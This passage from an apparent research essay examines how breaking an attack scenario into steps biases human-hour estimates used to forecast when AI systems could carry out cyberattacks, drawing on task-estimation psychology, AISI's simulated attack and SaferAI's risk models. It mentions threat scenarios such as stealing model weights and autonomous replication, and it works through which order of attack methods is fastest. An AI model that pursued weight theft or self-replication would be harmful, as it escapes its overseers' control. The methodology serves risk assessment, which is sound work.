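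The best evidence for this objection is also in Brooks. Charles Portman, a software manager at the British computer company ICL, found that his experienced teams took about twice as long as planned on their jobs, even though they had carefully estimated the hours for several hundred subtasks. Portman learned from their daily logs that they spent only half of the working week on programming and debugging. Meetings, paperwork, illness, broken machines and unrelated small jobs took the rest. This accounted for the whole error, although the overrun looks like exactly the failure that the arithmetic predicts.

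The teams' sums were therefore right about the technical work, including debugging. Their mistake was to assume that a week at the office contains a week of programming. An AI system has no paperwork and doesn't fall ill, so the original sums would have been the better figure to compare with its abilities. This evidence is only one manager's experience, which Brooks reports briefly and says matches his own, and the teams were doing a kind of work they knew. The seven Norwegian teams also knew their kind of work, and their sums exceeded the actual hours on average.

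Careless guessing can also make a sum too high. Suppose two steps each take 10 hours, and an estimator halves one and doubles the other. The guesses of 5 and 20 hours add up to 25 instead of 20, because doubling adds more hours than halving removes. METR compared its staff's estimates with later timings and found a spread of 1.05, which would make a sum of such estimates about 74% too high if the errors are lognormal and centred on the typical time. By coincidence, this is close to the 65% that has to be added to a sum of medians when σ is 1. An estimator could therefore get nearly the right total because two large errors cancel, but the errors won't necessarily be the same size.

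Timing steps separately can also count start-up work repeatedly. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and saw that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone doing 32 steps in a row doesn't need a new introduction to each. If a quarter of every 37.5-minute step were start-up time, 5 of the 20 hours would be mostly unnecessary, about as many as the chain of joints adds.

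People who have often done a step will remember its usual faults and can allow time for them. They are less likely to include the hours needed to fit it to a neighbouring step that somebody else described, or to return to step 1 because step 30 failed, since neither happened during the jobs they remember. If nobody has carried out the scenario, there may be no memories of joining its steps or recovering from its failures.

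Estimators therefore need to say whether their figure is a median, an average, or the time if everything goes well, and whether it includes connecting the step to the next one. A developer who says that booking pages usually take 16 hours has probably given a median. If the developer instead looks up the last ten sites and finds an average of 16 hours, from the first sketch to pages that worked with the rest of the site, that figure can go into the sum without correction.

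## How the choice of steps changes the total

An estimator who divides an attack into 32 steps will usually get a different total from one who divides it into four phases, even if both understand the work equally well. In experiments with everyday tasks, people tended to allow more time for a job when they estimated it in pieces, and they hardly noticed when a piece was missing. But the number of steps often matters less than where the estimator starts the scenario, which earlier work they include and whose hours they estimate.

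### Estimating a job in pieces

In 2004 Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping. Participants who first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for predicted more days than those who answered straight away. According to Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Kruger and Evans favoured the explanation that people don't naturally think through a task in enough detail. The shoppers who made lists still gave one figure for the whole job instead of adding up times for each gift, but the list reminded them of more of what the job involved.

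Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas found that listing parts of a task can also shorten an estimate, depending on which parts are named. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry in a word processor. Students who saw no parts gave an average estimate of 8.5 minutes. The average was 12.7 minutes when the question mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slow to insert, and 6.2 minutes when it mentioned italics and bold type. After adjustment for computer skills, only the italics and bold group differed clearly from the first group. In a later experiment about getting ready for a date, naming parts that people think of anyway made no significant difference. The wording of a question about a catastrophe scenario could therefore change the answer even if nobody adds up any hours.

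Other tests of listing a task's parts have had mixed results. According to *Backward planning*, the effect is weaker when a task has few parts, when the parts are easy or when the task is far in the future. Huang (2021) found no sign that breaking up a to-do list makes people less optimistic. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reports that naming parts lengthened estimates only where the uncertainty came from chance. Much of the uncertainty about a catastrophe scenario comes from ignorance, so listing its steps may lengthen estimates less.

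In all three of their experiments, Forsyth and Burt (2008) found that people set aside more time in total for the parts of a task than for the task as a whole. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, explain that adding up the parts helped when people would otherwise have allowed too little time, but gave too high a total when a single estimate was about right.

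Task length may explain part of this. In an earlier working paper, *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation* (2006), Forsyth and Burt reviewed comparisons of estimated and actual times. People underestimated 11 of the 13 tasks that lasted a day or more, but only 10 of the 18 that lasted less than an hour. Someone who divides a 20-hour attack into steps of 37.5 minutes may therefore replace one estimate that is probably too low with 32 that are almost as likely to be too high as too low.

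The Norwegian software teams don't fit this pattern, since their sums tended to be lower than their whole-task estimates. Forgotten work may explain the difference, because a thousand-hour software project has far more steps that people can forget than an office errand does.

Roy and colleagues' own experiment shows both effects. They had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then asked them how long each part and the whole session had taken. The table gives the medians in minutes.

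| Part | Actual time | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Song | 2.83 | 2.95 |
| News report | 2.95 | 3.08 |
| Questionnaire | 4.01 | 5.00 |
| Sum of the three | 9.79 | 11.03 |
| Whole session | 12.10 | 10.93 |

Medians don't add up exactly, so the sums are approximate. The participants overestimated the three parts by about 13% in total. But the parts made up only 81% of the session, because people also spent time on instructions between them. As an estimate of the whole session, the sum was therefore about 9% too low. In general,

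sum = W × share of the work listed × (1 + average overestimate of the listed steps)

where W is the actual total. A list that covers three quarters of the work gives exactly the right total if the estimator puts every listed step a third too high. An accurate total is therefore no proof of a complete list. These participants were remembering a session of 12 minutes, not predicting a project, but the formula applies to both.

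### Missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when parts are missing from a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw the full diagram, while others saw it with three branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the failures from the removed branches to "all other problems".

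*Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, gives the results. The last column shows the total that people who saw the full diagram attributed to the removed branches and to other problems.

| Group | Removed branches | Given to "all other problems" | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Students | battery, fuel system, engine | 23% | 61% |
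| Car mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. They moved about 41% of the removed branches' share to "all other problems", while students with the same diagram moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh given that difference. Only 16 mechanics saw the shortened diagram, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't fully adjust.

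The mechanics' figures give a rough idea of what an "other work" line in an estimate is worth. Suppose an attack really takes 20 hours and the list leaves out 44% of the work, so that the listed steps take 11.2 hours and everything else takes 8.8. An estimator gets the listed steps right but, like the mechanics, thinks that other work makes up only 21.5% of the total. The estimate is then

11.2 / (1 − 0.215) = 14.3 hours

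The extra line recovers about 3 of the 8.8 missing hours. This calculation treats shares of car trouble like shares of working time, which may not be justified. The "needed" column also comes from other people's judgments, not repair records, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when the diagram split it in two. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. The way a list is drawn up can therefore change people's estimate of the total as well as how they divide it among the parts.

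### Rounding and handovers

People tend to round their time estimates, and rounding matters more in a long list. Forsyth and Burt describe a study in which drivers guessed how long they would wait for petrol, and about three quarters of the guesses were multiples of five minutes. In their own first experiment, 40 students scheduled six small office jobs, three separately and three as a group. Most estimates were rounded and too high, and grouping the jobs made the estimates more accurate. Rounding probably doesn't fully explain why the parts receive more time than the whole, because this still happened in one of the 2008 experiments when people marked a time line instead of giving a figure.

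Rounding the length of each step can change the total substantially. AISI's simulated attack, again treated as 32 equal steps of 37.5 minutes, takes 20 hours. Rounding every step up to an hour gives 32 hours, or 60% more, while rounding to the nearest half hour gives 16. If the steps vary in length, the errors from rounding to the nearest unit mostly cancel out, but rounding up only ever adds time, about half a unit per step on average. For 32 steps and a unit of one hour, that adds about 16 hours.

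An estimator may also add a fixed time for each handover, when one worker explains the state of the job to the next. The table divides the same 20 hours into equal parts and adds 15 minutes for each handover.

| Number of parts | Length of each part | Total if each part is rounded up to a full hour | Total with handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 hours | 20 hours | 20.75 hours |
| 8 | 2.5 hours | 24 hours | 21.75 hours |
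| 16 | 75 minutes | 32 hours | 23.75 hours |
| 32 | 37.5 minutes | 32 hours | 27.75 hours |
| 64 | 18.75 minutes | 64 hours | 35.75 hours |

Rounding never adds real work, but handovers can. If four people each do one phase, the job has three handovers, and the right total is 20.75 hours even if the estimator's list has 32 lines. If one person does everything, there are no handovers. The number of handovers has to come from the way the job will be done. Splitting a line in two on paper doesn't add a worker who needs an explanation, or shorten the longest indivisible piece.

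### Start, end and earlier work

AISI's attacker starts with access to the network. If gaining that access took another 40 hours, an estimate that included it would be 60 hours instead of 20, a bigger change than any sensible rounding could cause. The estimator also has to decide whether to count the time spent choosing a target. Where the scenario ends matters just as much, and if the end state includes upkeep, there is no fixed total because the hours keep adding up for as long as the upkeep continues.

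The total also depends on whether earlier tool-building counts as a step. If a scenario takes 20 hours but relies on tools that took 100 hours to build beforehand, including that work raises the total to 120 hours.

Adding two published estimates together can also count a step twice or leave one out, depending on where each estimate begins and ends. Suppose one estimate gives 200 hours for stealing a model's weights, and another gives 100 hours for setting up autonomous replication. Each includes 30 hours to obtain computers. If the same computers serve both purposes, the combined scenario takes 270 hours, not 300. But if the first estimate ends when the thief has a copy of the weights, and the second begins with the model already running, the total leaves out the time needed to install the model.

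Shared preparation also causes double counting within a single list. Suppose eight of the 32 steps rely on the same test computer, which takes two hours to set up. An expert who estimates each step separately may include those two hours in all eight estimates. If the correct total is 20 hours with the setup counted once, the sum comes to 34. A finer list makes this mistake more likely, because more steps share the same preparation.

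### Alternative routes

A list can also contain steps that the attacker will never need. RAND's 38 methods for stealing weights are alternatives, and nobody would add them all up, but the mistake is less obvious when only one phase has alternatives. Suppose the simulated attack has four phases of five hours each, and an expert notes that two other methods, taking 8 and 12 hours, would also complete the third phase. Adding every line gives 40 hours, although the attack takes only 20.

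Murray and colleagues avoid the equivalent mistake in their cyber risk models by labelling each group of methods AND, OR or CHOICE. Their models combine probabilities, but the labels also work for hours. The last column below assumes that one method takes 5 hours and the other takes 8.

| Label | Meaning | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both methods | 13 |
| CHOICE | One method is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 5 or 8 |
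| OR | One method is enough, and the attacker can try both | 5 to 13 |

For OR, the expected hours depend on the order of the attempts. Let the first method take t₁ hours and work with probability p₁, and the second take t₂ hours and work with probability p₂. An attacker who starts with the first needs the second only if the first fails, so the expected time is

t₁ + (1 − p₁) × t₂

Starting with the second takes t₂ + (1 − p₂) × t₁. The first order is faster if p₂ × t₁ is less than p₁ × t₂, which is the same as

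t₁ / p₁ < t₂ / p₂

The attacker should therefore start with the method that has the lowest ratio of time to probability of success, which need not be the shortest. If a 5-hour method works 20% of the time and an 8-hour method works 80% of the time, the ratios are 25 and 10. Starting with the longer method takes 9 hours on average, and starting with the shorter one takes 11.4. An estimator who counted only the shortest method would have allowed 5 hours. The averages include cases in which both methods fail and the attacker needs something else.

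Many copies of an AI system could try both methods at once, which would use up to 13 human hours of work but finish sooner. When methods are joined by OR, the plan with the lowest total may therefore not be the fastest.

### Whose hours

The choice of reference worker can change the total more than everything discussed so far. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. If the same gap applied here and AISI's 20 hours described an insider who knew the network, a newcomer would need 100 to 360 hours. If the 20 hours described a newcomer instead, an insider would need one to four hours.

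Mixing insider and newcomer estimates is worse than using either alone. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each of which would take an insider 37.5 minutes and a newcomer five times as long. If the insider estimates 16 steps and the newcomer estimates the other 16, each based on their own speed, the total is 60 hours. This matches neither the 20 hours the insider would need for the whole attack nor the 100 hours the newcomer would need. The same thing can happen when an estimator takes the hours for different steps from different published sources.

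The next table compares the effects on the 20-hour estimate. The figures for getting in, tools, routes and preparation are the invented ones used above.

| Change to the estimate | New total | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Add 15-minute handovers between 32 steps | 27.75 hours | 1.4 |
| Round 32 steps up to an hour | 32 hours | 1.6 |
| Count shared preparation eight times | 34 hours | 1.7 |
| Add two unneeded methods | 40 hours | 2 |
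| Start outside the network | 60 hours | 3 |
| Include earlier tool-building | 120 hours | 6 |
| Replace an insider with a newcomer | 100 to 360 hours | 5 to 18 |

If the required time horizon rose in proportion to the total and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, rounding up would make the forecast a little over two months later, and replacing an insider with a newcomer would make it 8 to 15 months later. Handovers, a different starting point, earlier tools and a different worker can be legitimate changes because they describe different jobs, but counting preparation eight times or adding unneeded methods is an error.

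### Steps for probabilities and steps for hours

The right list of steps also depends on what the estimator wants to calculate. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, built their models to estimate damage rather than hours. They started from the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims and methods, and kept only those where failure would clearly defeat the attack.

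Murray and colleagues sometimes gave information gathering and resource acquisition a 100% chance of success. An attacker who fails at these steps never begins the attack, so they counted such failures as fewer attempts. They sometimes also gave avoiding detection a 100% chance, because their estimates for other steps already accounted for it.

A probability model can set preparation at 100% to avoid double counting, because multiplying by 100% changes nothing. The equivalent in a sum is zero hours, which would be wrong because preparation takes time even if it always succeeds. In the SolarWinds study, most of the expected work comes before the break-in, so someone who used a probability model's steps to add up hours could miss most of the total. Conversely, a step that takes two minutes and fails half the time adds almost nothing to the sum but halves the chance of success.

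Someone adding hours has to count every use of a repeated step, though later uses may go faster. If the first of ten uses takes three hours and the others take half an hour each, the total is 7.5 hours. Counting only the first use gives 3 hours, and multiplying it by ten gives 30. Murray and colleagues instead asked experts for one combined probability covering all uses of a category within an attack, partly because a method that has worked once is more likely to work again.

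Splitting an attack into many small steps can make it look harder, whether the model adds hours or multiplies probabilities. Suppose an expert never gives a step more than a 95% chance of success. An attack with 32 steps then has at most a 19% chance of success, even if every step is almost certain to work. Never allowing less than an hour for a step inflates the total hours in the same way. Murray and colleagues limited the effect by not splitting categories that nearly always succeed.

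Hours could still affect the result of such a model by limiting the number of attempts. An attacker with 2,000 working hours a year could make 100 attempts at 20 hours each, but only about 62 at 32 hours each. If nothing else changed, rounding every step up to an hour would cut the expected damage by more than a third.

### Reporting the estimate

Estimators can prevent many of these misunderstandings by stating where the count starts and ends, and who the reference worker is, before they give any hours. If one of these choices is disputable, they can publish two totals that differ only in that choice. Murray and colleagues make a similar comparison for ransomware, which locks victims' files and demands payment to unlock them. They model the same kind of attacker and method against small and large companies to see whether AI helps attackers take on better-defended targets.

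Estimators should mark each step as necessary or as one of several alternatives, list preparation shared by several steps on its own line, and round only at the end. They can also merge the 32 steps into four phases and ask somebody else to estimate those. If the two totals differ widely, the way the work was divided may be affecting the answer, although the two people might also disagree about the work.

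Unlisted work needs an explicit line, and its size should come from finished projects where possible, because even the mechanics allowed only half of what was missing. Earlier tool-building should stand apart from the total, so that readers can include it or not. For AISI's range, a report might look like this, with invented figures for everything except the 20 hours:

| Entry | Human hours |
|---|---|
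| 32 listed steps, from network access to full control | 20 |
| Unlisted work, a third of the listed hours | 6.7 |
| **Total with existing tools** | **26.7** |
| Earlier tool-building, not in the total | 100 |
| Whole-task estimate by another person | 45 |

Someone other than the person estimating the steps should estimate the whole task, as Jørgensen advises for software. Roy and colleagues found that people who began by estimating the news report, which they tended to overestimate, also gave longer estimates for the questionnaire and the whole session. The first estimate had apparently influenced the later ones, so if several people estimate the steps, they should take them in different orders. In this example the two totals are 18 hours apart. The estimator should publish both and ask the second person what the extra hours were for, because some of the answers may be steps that belong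 on the list.
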